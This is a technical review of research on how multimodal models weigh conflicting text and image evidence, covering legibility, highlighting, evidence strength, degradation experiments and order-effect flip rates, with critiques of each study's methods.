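A multimodal model's preprocessing software resizes such a picture to fit limits set by the developer, then divides it into small squares called patches. The model converts the patches into visual tokens, which it processes alongside the text tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL, each visual token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture of 336 by 336 pixels becomes 12 × 12 = 144 tokens. Shrinking the text puts more letters into each token's square.

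The same change in resolution can affect two models very differently. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) rendered exam questions at 50, 100 and 200 dots per inch (DPI). According to the paper's supplement, an average question took up 106 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL at 50 DPI and 978 at 200 DPI, compared with 142 tokens as text. InternVL3-14B used about 1,600 visual tokens at every resolution.

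### Legibility

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared models' accuracy on questions presented as text and as images. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 76.0% of MMLU exam questions correctly when they were shown as text and 68.5% when they were shown as images in 16-point Arial. For the two models in these first tests, accuracy was lowest at 9 points and generally highest at 32 to 48 points. Times New Roman and Cambria gave results similar to Arial, but Brush Script, which imitates handwriting, lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score to 64.5%.

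The handwriting font had almost no effect on scores at larger sizes. At 32 points, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72.3% in Brush Script and 72.6% in Arial, and at 48 points it scored 74.0% and 74.3%. This suggests that the font mattered at 16 points because small handwriting is hard to read. Some larger models also performed well with small print. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.1% on MMLU whether the questions appeared as text or as 9-point images.

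Liu and colleagues then built a benchmark of 1,500 questions and tested more than 30 models. Switching from text to images lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points for MiMo-VL-7B-RL and 31.0 for NEO-9B-SFT. These figures partly reflect the choice of renderings, because 855 of the 1,500 questions used 9-point text, Brush Script or both. Layout mattered less. When the team varied image width and margins for two models, each model's accuracy on images stayed within a range of about three points and well below its accuracy on text.

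A model may score lower on images because it misread the question or because it read it correctly but reasoned less well. To tell these apart, van Sprang and colleagues asked 15 models to transcribe each image as well as answer the question in it. They used 1,085 MMLU questions, each in three fonts and at three resolutions. For six of the models, the table compares accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model transcribed perfectly.

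| Model | Images transcribed perfectly at 50 DPI | Accuracy on all questions, 50 DPI | Accuracy on all questions, 200 DPI | Accuracy if transcribed perfectly, 50 DPI | Accuracy if transcribed perfectly, 200 DPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.4% | 73.4% | 83.8% | 82.1% | 83.6% |
| Mistral Small | 73.9% | 74.6% | 81.4% | 78.3% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1% | 65.2% | 71.5% | 67.3% | 71.9% |
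| GPT-5-mini | 89.6% | 83.1% | 87.5% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| InternVL3-14B | 88.9% | 80.2% | 83.5% | 80.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 73.9% | 71.6% | 70.9% | 76.1% | 71.4% |

At the lower resolution, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell by about ten points on all questions but by only 1.5 points on those it had transcribed perfectly, so most of the loss came from misreading. Misreading also caused most of its drop in accuracy with the font Courier New. Over all questions, it scored 76.3% in Courier New and 82.7% in DejaVu Sans, but on perfectly transcribed questions it scored 83.2% and 84.3%. For 12 of the 15 models, accuracy on perfectly transcribed questions varied by no more than two points between the three fonts.

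Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that resolution matters even when a model reads correctly, and the results for GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-7B support this. But the questions that a model can transcribe perfectly at 50 DPI may be easier than the rest, which would inflate its score at that resolution. This may be why Gemma-3-12B seems to do better at 50 DPI than at 200. Restricting the comparison to questions that a model transcribed perfectly at both resolutions would avoid the problem.

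*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that font had a much larger effect, changing accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, with the worst results in a handwriting font. The paper discusses earlier work that found font had no effect on whether a model gives consistent answers to text and images, and suggests that font affects accuracy more than consistency. This can't explain why van Sprang and colleagues also found little effect on accuracy. A more likely reason is that they used fonts they had checked for legibility and left out questions that a model had misread.

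### How misreading can look like a preference

These accuracy tests measure whether a model can answer a question shown as an image. Poor legibility can also distort the gap G, which Lee and colleagues used to measure which source a model follows.

Suppose a model follows the image 60% of the time and the text 40% when it can read both, so G is 20. If one image in ten is unreadable, and the model follows the text in those cases, the rates become 54% and 46%, and G falls to 8. If four in ten are unreadable, the rates become 36% and 64%, and G falls to −28. The model would then appear to prefer text, although it still favours images when it can read them.

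To check whether the standard images were legible, Lee and colleagues had three models transcribe them. They scored the transcriptions with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely two texts match, on a scale from 0 to 100. All the scores were above 98, so poor legibility is unlikely to explain the main results for these models.

It may also be sensible for a model to give less weight to a badly blurred image, since its reading of that image is less reliable. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) studies such cases by degrading text and images in steps.

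### Swapping the preprocessing

To test how preprocessing affects source following, Lee and colleagues chose two models with opposite tendencies. In the single-passage test on NQ-SWAP, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the passage more often when it was an image (G = +9.71), while LLaVA-v1.6-7B followed it more often when it was text (G = −34.92). The paper's main results give a lower starting value for Qwen2.5-VL (+3.80), but the difference is small compared with the effect of the swap.

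The team prepared Qwen2.5-VL's images in the style of LLaVA, resizing each picture, cutting it into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels, and adding a separate view of it at the same size. The model's weights, the prompt and the scoring stayed the same. G fell from +9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's value. Text passages don't go through this step, so the change should come entirely from the images. If so, the two values of G imply that Qwen2.5-VL followed image passages about 62% less often than before.

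Lee and colleagues conclude that preprocessing alone is enough to reproduce LLaVA's tendency in a different model. However, the close match could be a coincidence. Qwen2.5-VL normally receives a page as one picture, and cutting it into tiles can split lines and words. If this made some passages unreadable, the model would have relied on its stored knowledge instead, which would have lowered G. LLaVA transcribed the standard images almost perfectly, so its low G must have another cause. A transcription test of Qwen2.5-VL on the tiled images would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report one.

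The team also tried the reverse, resizing images by Qwen2.5-VL's rule before giving them to LLaVA. G moved only from −34.92 to −30.91. But LLaVA's software still applied its own processing afterwards, so the swap was only partial, as the team acknowledges, and the small effect does not show that LLaVA's preference for text is independent of its preprocessing.

Some image processing affects models even when people can't see the difference. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) asked nine models which of two marked points in a photograph was closer to the camera. Changing the level of JPEG compression changed the models' ranking considerably. On a more general set of image questions, the same change caused only one pair of models to swap places.

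Marker shape also mattered. Replacing the round markers with squares lowered InternVL3-8B's accuracy from 76.5% to 63.5% and its rank from fourth to eighth. Larger label text moved the model from fourth to third, above Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the published percentages imply a test of only 85 questions, so that rise came from one extra correct answer. Judging depth at two exact points depends on fine visual detail, so these results may not carry over to large, clear text.

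### Colour on the page and colour on the answer

Lee and colleagues also changed the colours of their rendered passages, using part of NQ-SWAP. Making all the text red or the whole background yellow didn't change G much from its value with black text on white. G changed much more when they applied the same colours only to the phrase containing the answer. This happened in both models they tested, whether the image came before or after the competing text. They published these results as charts, without exact figures.

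They conclude that the instability of modality preferences is "not an artifact of font, color, or background choice". Their experiment supports this for the two colour changes they tried, but every image used the same font, DejaVu Sans. In preliminary checks, they varied the font size from 24 to 32 and the text width from 600 to 1,000 pixels, and they say only that these changes had little effect. Tests by van Sprang and colleagues suggest that another clear font would make little difference to accuracy, but those tests did not involve conflicting sources.

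Van Sprang and colleagues, by contrast, report that most models answered more accurately when the text was coloured, especially in red or yellow. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, scored 81.9% with black text and 86.8% with red text at the same resolution.

This result is weaker than it looks, because each question appeared in only one of six colours. The score for red text comes from about 180 questions, while the score for black text covers the full set. At about 80% accuracy, a score based on 180 questions has a standard error of about three points. Red text beat black for 13 of the 15 models, and blue text did worse than black for ten of them. We would expect this pattern if the questions in red happened to be easier and those in blue harder.

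According to the supplement, every model also scored higher with at least one colour than with black. With six colours, this is likely to happen by chance. If colour had no effect, and each colour's score were equally likely to fall above or below the score for black, a model would score higher with at least one colour 98% of the time. Showing every question in every colour would be a fair test. Until someone does this, the finding is not strong evidence against the small effect of whole-page colour that Lee and colleagues found.

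### Marks on answer options

Earlier experiments showed that emphasis can change a model's answer. In *Measuring Agreeableness Bias in Multimodal Models*, Lim and Lee (2024) gave models pictures of multiple-choice questions, first unmarked and then with one option marked. For factual questions from MMLU, the researchers marked an option by filling in the bubble next to it and colouring its text. The table shows how often each model chose option C or D before and after it was marked.

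| Model | Chose C, unmarked | Chose C, marked | Chose D, unmarked | Chose D, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.8% | 72.7% | 36.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude Haiku | 25.0% | 45.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.8% | 42.5% | 17.7% | 41.3% |
| LLaVA | 24.5% | 22.8% | 21.3% | 22.4% |

Marking option C cut Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 73.0% to 49.8%, but LLaVA hardly reacted to the marks. In a separate test, Lim and Lee doubled the font size of one option without filling in its bubble or colouring its text. GPT-4o mini gave that option a higher probability, so font size alone could affect a choice.

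The effect depended on the design of the mark. On questions about social situations, Claude Haiku chose option C 47% of the time when nothing was marked. When the picture looked like a web page and option C had a light blue highlight, the share rose to 62%. In a different layout, with a filled bubble and a yellow highlight, the model chose option C every time, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 44%. The two layouts differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether the bubble, the colour or something else caused the larger effect.

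### When emphasis is a legitimate cue

Whether the effect of a mark is an artefact depends on what the model is asked to do. If a user uploads a completed exam sheet and asks the model to record the student's answers, the filled bubbles are the relevant content. If the user asks which answers are correct, the bubbles show only what the student believed. That might be useful evidence if the student was likely to know the answers, but Lim and Lee marked each option in turn, whether or not it was correct, so a model that followed their marks was relying on an irrelevant feature.

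A highlight is harder to classify in a test of which task a model prefers, because a user who highlights one of two tasks probably wants the model to do it. If the model chooses that task, it may be doing what the user wants, and the choice may be weak evidence of which task it would choose without the highlight. A larger font is more ambiguous, since it may only be part of the page design.

It is reasonable for a model to pay attention to highlighted parts of a document, because people highlight what they consider relevant. But a highlight does not make a statement more likely to be true. In the conflict test by Lee and colleagues, the answer in the image was highlighted, while the competing text had no emphasis. Text can carry emphasis too, through capital letters or asterisks, although the team describes this kind of visual variation as something that text evidence lacks. Emphasising the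 answers in both sources would make the comparison fairer.

The font can also be a legitimate cue. A handwritten note and a printed page may come from different kinds of sources, and a model could reasonably trust one more than the other. But in a test that compares text with images, the researcher usually wants the two versions to differ only in format, and a handwriting font would add a hint about the passage's source.

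To find out whether a model treats a mark as a sign of what the user wants, researchers could show it the same picture with different explanations of the mark. They could say either that the user highlighted their preferred option or that a computer highlighted one at random. If the effect disappeared in the random case, the model was probably using the highlight as information about the user. If the effect stayed just as strong, the highlight was changing the answer regardless of its meaning. Lim and Lee didn't explain the marks to the models, so their results fit either possibility.

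## Does the result depend on what the competing evidence contains?

A passage and a picture can both be legible but differ in how directly they answer a question. Suppose a user asks what colour the sky was and supplies a passage saying it was grey and a photograph showing it as blue. The passage states the colour in words, while the photograph requires the model to find the sky and name its colour. If the model answers "grey", it may give more weight to text than to images, or the passage may have been stronger evidence. We can't tell which explanation is right from the share of answers that follow the text.

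Several of the studies of text and images kept only questions that a model could answer correctly from either source alone. This doesn't solve the problem, because a model can be right with very different levels of confidence. A question would pass the check even if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 99% after reading the passage and 60% after seeing the photograph.

### Strength and weight in one formula

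*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* separates the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives to its form. The formula follows research on how people combine sight with their other senses:

s = π + w_T × e_T + w_V × e_V

Here s is the log-odds that the model gives the text's answer instead of the image's, given both sources. The prior, π, is its leaning between the same two answers given neither source. The text evidence, e_T, is how far the passage alone moves the model from its prior, and the visual evidence, e_V, is how far the image alone moves it. Since the image supports the other answer, e_V is normally negative. The weights w_T and w_V measure how much of each movement remains when the model has both sources. A weight of 1 means a source moves the model as much in combination as it does alone.

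The researchers measured these quantities with four prompts: the question alone, the question with the passage, the question with the image, and the question with both. For each prompt, they averaged each answer's log-probability over its tokens, then subtracted the image answer's average from the text answer's. This score only approximates true log-odds, but averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. The score for the question alone is π. Subtracting π from the passage-only score gives e_T, and subtracting it from the image-only score gives e_V. The researchers fitted the two weights separately for each model and question set.

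A model can weight images more heavily than text and still follow the text, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let w_T be 0.5, w_V be 0.8 and π be 0. If the passage states the answer outright and the photograph is hard to interpret, e_T might be 5 and e_V might be −2. Then s = 2.5 − 1.6 = 0.9, and the model gives the text's answer 71% of the time. With a clearer photograph, e_V might be −4, so s = 2.5 − 3.2 = −0.7 and the share falls to 33%. Changing only the photograph reversed the apparent preference, even though the weights stayed the same.

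### How much stronger was the text?

The researchers tested the formula on 2,765 conflicts involving scanned documents, everyday photographs and street scenes. They blurred each image and replaced a growing share of the passage's words, each in six steps, which made 36 combinations. They fitted the weights on the 11 combinations in which at least one source was intact, then predicted the scores for new questions in the other 25. The formula explained between 69% and 86% of the variation in the four models' scores. A simpler rule, in which a model follows whichever source makes it more confident, explained only 45% to 61%, so the models seem to blend the two sources instead of picking one.

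With intact inputs, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the visual evidence, depending on the model and question set. For larger versions of three of the models, the range was 1.2 to 3.4. The table gives the averages for everyday photographs, and its last column applies the formula to them. A positive figure means the model leans towards the text's answer.

| Model | Text weight | Image weight | Text evidence | Visual evidence | Prior | Predicted score |
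|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.86 | 0.59 | 4.78 | −3.42 | 0.04 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.43 | 0.76 | 6.13 | −3.01 | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 12.03 | −8.53 | 0.69 | 3.39 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.48 | 0.77 | 8.34 | −2.95 | −0.24 | 1.48 |

GLM-4.6V-Flash shows the same pattern as the invented example. It weights images about 1.6 times as heavily as text, but the passages were nearly three times as strong as the images, so it leans towards text. Qwen3.5-4B also weights images more heavily than text on all three question sets, but its predicted score rises from 0.05 for documents to 1.00 for street scenes, where the images were weakest compared with the text. Someone who measured only how often it followed each source would probably conclude that its preference had changed.

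The paper argues that the "blind faith in text" Deng and colleagues reported results largely from stronger text evidence. This is plausible, since two of the paper's three question sets use Deng and colleagues' passages. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text more weight on photographs, so the strength of the passages isn't the whole explanation, even among these four models. The paper also didn't test LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which showed the strongest preference for text in the earlier study.

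The weights carried over to a different kind of damage, which is one reason to take them seriously. When the researchers blacked out pixels instead of blurring the image, and made the passages vaguer instead of scrambling them, the old weights predicted the new scores almost as well as freshly fitted ones. But the weights varied between question sets. Qwen2.5-VL-3B weighted the two forms almost equally on documents but weighted text 1.45 times as heavily as the image on photographs, so a weight describes a model on one kind of question, not the model in general.

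The weights may also include an effect of order, because the prompt with both sources always put the image before the text. When the researchers added a constant to the formula, it favoured the text's answer for all four models on all three question sets, by 0.08 to 0.60. Either an advantage for the last source or a fixed leaning towards text would produce such a constant. If coming last helps, the order worked against images, which makes the image-favouring weights of Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V more convincing than the text-favouring weights of Qwen2.5-VL. When the researchers fitted averages instead of individual questions, the image-favouring weights remained, but Qwen2.5-VL's apparent bias towards text on street scenes mostly disappeared.

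"Strength" here means strength for a particular model. With intact inputs, models favoured the intended answer in 69% to 91% of cases when given only the image, and in 92% to 96% when given only the text. The visual evidence is therefore weaker partly because either models misread clear pictures or some pictures are ambiguous even when intact.

### Making one source harder to read

If the balance of evidence drives the choice, damaging one source should push a model towards the other. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, measured the size of this push in each direction. They kept one source clean and varied the legibility of the other across four levels, from clean to heavily degraded. They added blur and noise to images, and also reduced the contrast at the worst level. In text, they deleted or replaced 8%, 18% or 35% of the characters.

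The arithmetic tests paired a picture of one word problem with the text of another, so the answer showed which problem the model had solved. The chart test paired each of 229 charts with a short report that gave a different answer to the same question. The table shows how far the preference moved towards the clean source between the clean and worst levels, measured as the median change in average log-probability per token.

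| Model | Arithmetic: picture degraded | Arithmetic: text degraded | Charts: chart degraded | Charts: report degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.06 | 1.19 | 2.96 | 1.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 1.01 | 3.24 | 1.78 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.75 | 4.84 | 7.38 | 4.48 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.75 | 1.51 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 1.98 | 1.59 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.06 | 1.40 | 3.45 | 2.56 |

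On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, damage to the text moved five of the six models much more than damage to the picture did, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed little difference. On SVAMP, another arithmetic benchmark, the same five models showed this pattern and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the reverse. On charts, damage to the image moved all six models more. Image damage still had the larger effect when Ghosh and colleagues replaced each chart with a picture of a plain table containing the same numbers, so the effect did not require bars and axes.

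In the additive formula, a shift equals a source's weight multiplied by the evidence it has lost. LLaVA-OneVision-7B shifted very little when the arithmetic picture became hard to read. The picture may have contributed almost nothing to the model's immediate answer, so there was little evidence to lose. If so, the two tests could give opposite results without any change in how the model weights images.

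Ghosh and colleagues tried to correct for unequal damage by measuring how much accuracy each model lost when it received only the degraded source. Dividing the shifts by these losses did not change the main pattern. But accuracy is a rough measure of the strength of the evidence, because a model can get an answer right by a wide or a narrow margin. They also acknowledge that the sources in the chart test are not equally direct, since the model can read the relevant figure in the report but must locate and interpret it in the chart.

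They repeated the chart test on two larger commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, using written answers because the companies don't expose the probabilities. Both models moved further when the chart was damaged than when the report was. However, both already followed the chart on most questions, so damaging the report could not push them much further towards it. GPT-5.6-Luna's arithmetic result has the same weakness. With clean sources, it followed the text in 60% to 66% of its attributable answers, so that share could rise by only 34 to 40 points. Its shifts were 32 points towards the text and 61 towards the picture, both close to the maximum. Heavy damage to either source apparently made the model switch almost completely to the other, and the difference between the shifts mostly reflects its initial preference for the text.

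### Uncertainty about each source alone

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, varied how hard the sources were to interpret rather than how hard they were to read. The main task was to name the colour of a shape. Easy images contained one large shape, while in hard ones the target was small, partly hidden or surrounded by other shapes. In an easy text, the square was described as blue, and in a hard one, as the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings.

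For each source alone, the team measured the entropy H of the model's answer, which is near zero when the model is confident and rises as it spreads its probability over more answers. They then calculated the relative uncertainty:

ΔH = 2 × (H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

If the entropy is 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image, ΔH is −1, which means the model is more confident about the text. ΔH ranges from −2 to 2. All six models tested, from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, became steadily less likely to follow the text as ΔH rose. *Beyond Fixed Biases*, which presents the same framework, reports that this trend also holds for other measures of uncertainty.

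A model's balance point is the value of ΔH at which it follows each source half the time. A balance point below zero means the text must be easier than the image before the model follows each equally often, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as an inherent preference for images. The LLaVA models had balance points near or above zero, and the Qwen models had negative ones.

Comparing two models by their balance points can reverse the ranking given by their following rates. Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point, meaning that it continued to follow images even when the text was considerably easier. The researchers attribute the difference in rates largely to the dataset. Qwen2-VL was better at reading these particular images, so the image was the easier source for more of the questions.

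The balance point also depends partly on the test. Because ΔH is a ratio, entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same value as 0.2 and 0.6, although the model is almost certain of both answers only in the first case. When the team split the questions by total entropy, the trend held in both halves, but the balance points were closer to zero in the higher-entropy half.

### Naming a subject or showing it

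Sometimes the evidence stays the same and only the form of the question changes. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a written passage containing a false claim about a celebrity, building or artwork, then asked about that claim. The question either named the subject or showed a picture of it. They kept only subjects that a model could recognise and facts it could recall, so that its stored knowledge competed with the passage.

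Gemma-3-12B gave its stored answer about a building's country 2% of the time when the question named the building and 83% of the time when it showed a picture of the building. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave its stored answer about who made an artwork 4% of the time when the question named the artwork and 52% of the time when it showed a picture. Neither model showed a difference for a celebrity's year of birth, and the larger Gemma-3-27B showed little or no difference for most facts.

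Paraselli and colleagues traced the gap to timing inside three of the models. A name lets the model connect the question to the passage early, which suppresses the layers that would otherwise recall the stored fact. Recognising a picture takes more layers, and by then the recall has already happened. Blocking the connection between a name and the passage made the models give stored answers more often, while blocking it for pictures changed little. The passage was equally clear in both conditions, but the models used it less when shown a picture, which could easily be mistaken for distrust of written passages.

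### Rewritten passages and swapped answers

Lee and colleagues presented the same passage both as text and as a picture of text, which removes most of the difference in directness because both versions state the answer. Their results still depended heavily on the passages, and the gap G between following images and following text was generally wider on ConflictQA than on NQ-SWAP.

ConflictQA has a separately written passage for each answer, while NQ-SWAP uses the same passage and changes only the answer. When Lee and colleagues masked the answers, 97.9% of the paired passages in NQ-SWAP were identical, and none in ConflictQA were. Lee and colleagues suggest that the form of the evidence matters more when the competing sources differ more in meaning.

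This remains a hypothesis. They measured the overlap between a passage supporting the original answer and one supporting a false answer, but the conflict test usually set two false passages against each other. In NQ-SWAP, two edited copies of one passage should also be nearly identical, but the overlap between ConflictQA's two false passages is unknown. The pattern also has exceptions. For example, when the image came first, InternVL3-38B had a larger gap on NQ-SWAP (−40) than on ConflictQA (−21).

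Apart from the distance between passages, the datasets differ in how often models consistently followed one source or the other. These rates come from combining G with the published percentage-point differences. With the image first, the ten open models consistently followed one source on about 71% to 94% of ConflictQA questions. On NQ-SWAP the range was about 47% to 61%, excluding Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose published figures contradict each other. The NQ-SWAP passages seem to have been weaker evidence overall, perhaps because swapping a name leaves other details that still fit the original answer.

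Weaker evidence could shrink the gap by itself. If a model gives images a weight of 0.8 and text a weight of 0.5, and both sources have a strength of 6, the image leads by 1.8 in log-odds and the model follows it 86% of the time. If both have a strength of 2, the lead falls to 0.6 and the model follows the image 65% of the time. Nobody has fitted the additive formula to these datasets, so this is only an alternative explanation. A direct test would pair each question with both a fully rewritten passage and one where only the answer is swapped, and would measure the strength of every passage alone.

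### Formal rules, plain language and examples

The same problem arises when all the evidence is text. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models two incompatible descriptions of a mathematical function and asked for its value at one input. The descriptions might specify 9x − 23 and 9x − 27, which give −158 and −162 at x = −15, so the answer shows which description the model followed. The team wrote each function in four forms: plain language, formal notation, sentences containing formal notation, and a list of inputs with their outputs.

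If formal notation always described the first function and plain language the second, a preference for notation would look the same as a preference for the first function. The model might prefer one function because it is simpler to calculate or has a more typical-looking answer. The team therefore used four trials for every pair of forms, A and B. In the table, r is the model's preference for form A, c is its preference for function 1, and p is its preference for whichever description comes second, all in log-odds.

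| First description | Second description | Log-odds of following form A |
|---|---|---|
| A, function 1 | B, function 2 | r + c − p |
| B, function 1 | A, function 2 | r − c + p |
| A, function 2 | B, function 1 | r − c − p |
| B, function 2 | A, function 1 | r + c + p |

Over the four trials, c and p each appear twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so they cancel and the average is r. This works because each form carries each answer in turn, which is hard to arrange with natural photographs. Wang and colleagues averaged percentages instead of log-odds, so their figures understate how strong the preferences are.

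Across 550 conflicts, models followed formal notation over plain language in 87% of the answers that matched either function, and over examples in 93%. They followed plain language over examples 78% of the time, and formal notation over sentences containing it only 60% of the time.

Order mattered most in that last comparison, where the second description won 68% of the time, compared with 51% to 55% in the other five. As with the portfolio choices, position matters most when the preference is weak. A constant position effect of about 0.78 in log-odds would give the second description 68% of the wins when the forms are nearly tied, but only about 54% when one form wins 93% of the time. But it would also predict 62% for plain language against examples, which is more than the team found. One likely reason is that the average for this pair combines models with opposite and sometimes strong preferences.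 Llama-3.3-70B followed the examples in 3% of cases and GPT-5.4-nano in 56%.

The symmetric design balances which answer each form supports, but it doesn't make the forms equally informative. A model has to infer the function from ten or fewer examples, much as it has to interpret a photograph, so examples may do poorly because they are weak evidence as well as because the model gives them little weight. The team also notes that the forms differ in length and detail.

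Models don't always follow the source that gives the answer more directly. In another test, with 100 conflicts in Boolean logic, one source was a formula and the other was a truth table listing the output for every possible input. Models followed the formula 88% of the time, even though they had to work out the answer from it and could have looked it up in the table. When the documentation for a piece of code conflicted with its tests, the preference varied between models, with Gemma-3-4B-IT following the tests in 17% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 97%. Claude ran with a high reasoning setting and Gemma with its default, so the difference may come partly from the settings.

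The content of the evidence had its clearest effect in 166 conflicts over medical rules, such as the minimum age for a drug. The team paired each genuine threshold from a drug label with an altered one, making the genuine rule the stricter of the two in about half the cases. All nine models favoured the stricter rule, choosing it 52% to 87% of the time, but they chose the genuine rule only 51% to 57% of the time. The models that clearly favoured strictness chose the genuine rule 70% to 91% of the time when it was stricter and 17% to 43% when it was more permissive. If the team had always made the altered threshold more permissive, these models would have appeared to recognise the correct rule.

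## Is the instability real, or a product of chance and scoring?

A model's apparent sensitivity to the setup can itself be an artefact of the test. Researchers usually infer this sensitivity when the model's answer changes after a change in the setup, but the model might have changed its answer anyway if it had received the same prompt twice. The scoring software might also have counted two equivalent answers as different. Or the supposedly irrelevant change might have altered the question, making a new answer the right one.

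### Running the same prompt again

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Repeated runs on a company's servers can still differ, because the hardware and the number of requests processed together slightly change the arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that small change can determine which one the model picks.

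The flip rate is the share of test items whose answer changes when only the setup changes. The noise floor is the share whose answer changes when the same input is run again. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise floor on 150 tasks that required a model to call a software function correctly. Over ten runs at temperature zero, the result changed on one task for Llama 3.1 8B, three for Llama 3.3 70B and four for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

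Answers to open-ended tasks can vary far more. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.8 to identify the main themes in the same 1,000 customer comments. Even after they matched themes with similar meanings, about three-quarters of the themes in an average pair of answers had no match in the other answer.

Researchers can also underestimate the noise floor if they repeat a test only within one day. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dating the Model* that some systems add the current date to the prompt without showing it to the user. GPT-5.1 got identical scores when the team ran each benchmark twice on the same day, but its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, varied by up to 4% over a week. A researcher who tested one order of options on Monday and the other on Tuesday could mistake an effect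 of the date for an effect of order.

Variation from rewording a request has to be measured the same way as the floor, which is the variation from repeating the request unchanged. Chen and colleagues report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as repeating, but they measured changes in the total score for repeats and changes in individual task results for rewordings. Changes on individual tasks largely cancel out in a total. Compared with the task-level variation for repeats, which their appendix also gives, rewording caused about 4.5 times as much variation for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.7 times as much for Gemini, and about the same amount for Llama 3.3 70B.

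### Six orders per item

The broadest audit of order effects in multimodal models is by Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*. They tested six commercial and 12 open models on 12 datasets in May 2026, with more than 400,000 trials. They reordered five kinds of material, usually in six different orders per item, and calculated:

flip rate = (items with more than one distinct answer across the six runs) / (all items)

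When the researchers shuffled the answer options, they compared the content of the answers a model chose and ignored the letters. The table shows the average flip rate for all 18 models and the individual rates for three of the commercial models.

| What changed order | All 18 models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36% | 11% | 13% | 9% |
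| Evidence passages | 41% | 13% | 24% | 23% |
| Ranked documents from a search | 26% | 8% | 11% | 26% |
| Images in a set | 24% | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| Mixed text and images | 50% | 25% | 26% | 24% |
| Average of the five kinds | 35% | 13% | 17% | 19% |

Every model flipped on some items. More capable models flipped less often, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 between capability and flip rate. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped on 13.4% of items on average.

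These figures depend on the number of orders. An item counts as flipped if even one of its six answers differs from the rest, so a seventh order can add flipped items but never remove them. Suppose a model ignores order but departs from its usual answer 5% of the time by chance. With two runs per item, its flip rate is 1 − 0.95² − 0.05², or 9.5%. With six runs it is 26.5%, although the model is no less stable. Flip rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of runs.

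A ranking of models by flip rate is also uncertain. Paruchuri and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about eight percentage points for a flip rate based on 150 items, so the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 may be due to chance. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) checked a similar ranking of eight models by resampling the test prompts. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the resamples, but the top two each kept their place in only 68%.

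### Subtracting the noise floor

To estimate how much of the flipping came from order, Paruchuri and colleagues ran the same order six times and subtracted:

excess from order = flip rate across six orders − flip rate across six runs of one order

They did this at temperature zero, and only for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. After setting aside one flawed image dataset, they reported results for both models on three datasets. The table shows the two datasets for which they gave the floor itself.

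| Dataset | Model | Six orders | One order, six runs | Excess from order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFrameQA (sets of medical images) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| MedXpertQA (medical evidence passages) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 11% | 9 points |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 15% | 6 points |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the floor was about 70% of the flip rate on both datasets. On MMLU-Pro exam questions with shuffled answer options, subtracting the floor left between 51% and 75% of the flip rate. Order therefore had an effect in all these conditions, but much of the raw flip rate would have appeared without any reordering.

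The appendix also gives overall floors of 12.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, close to their average flip rates of 13% and 18% in the main audit. Subtracting the floors from the flip rates would be a mistake because they come from different mixes of questions. Still, the best model's 13% flip rate is probably well above the share of items on which order changed the answer.

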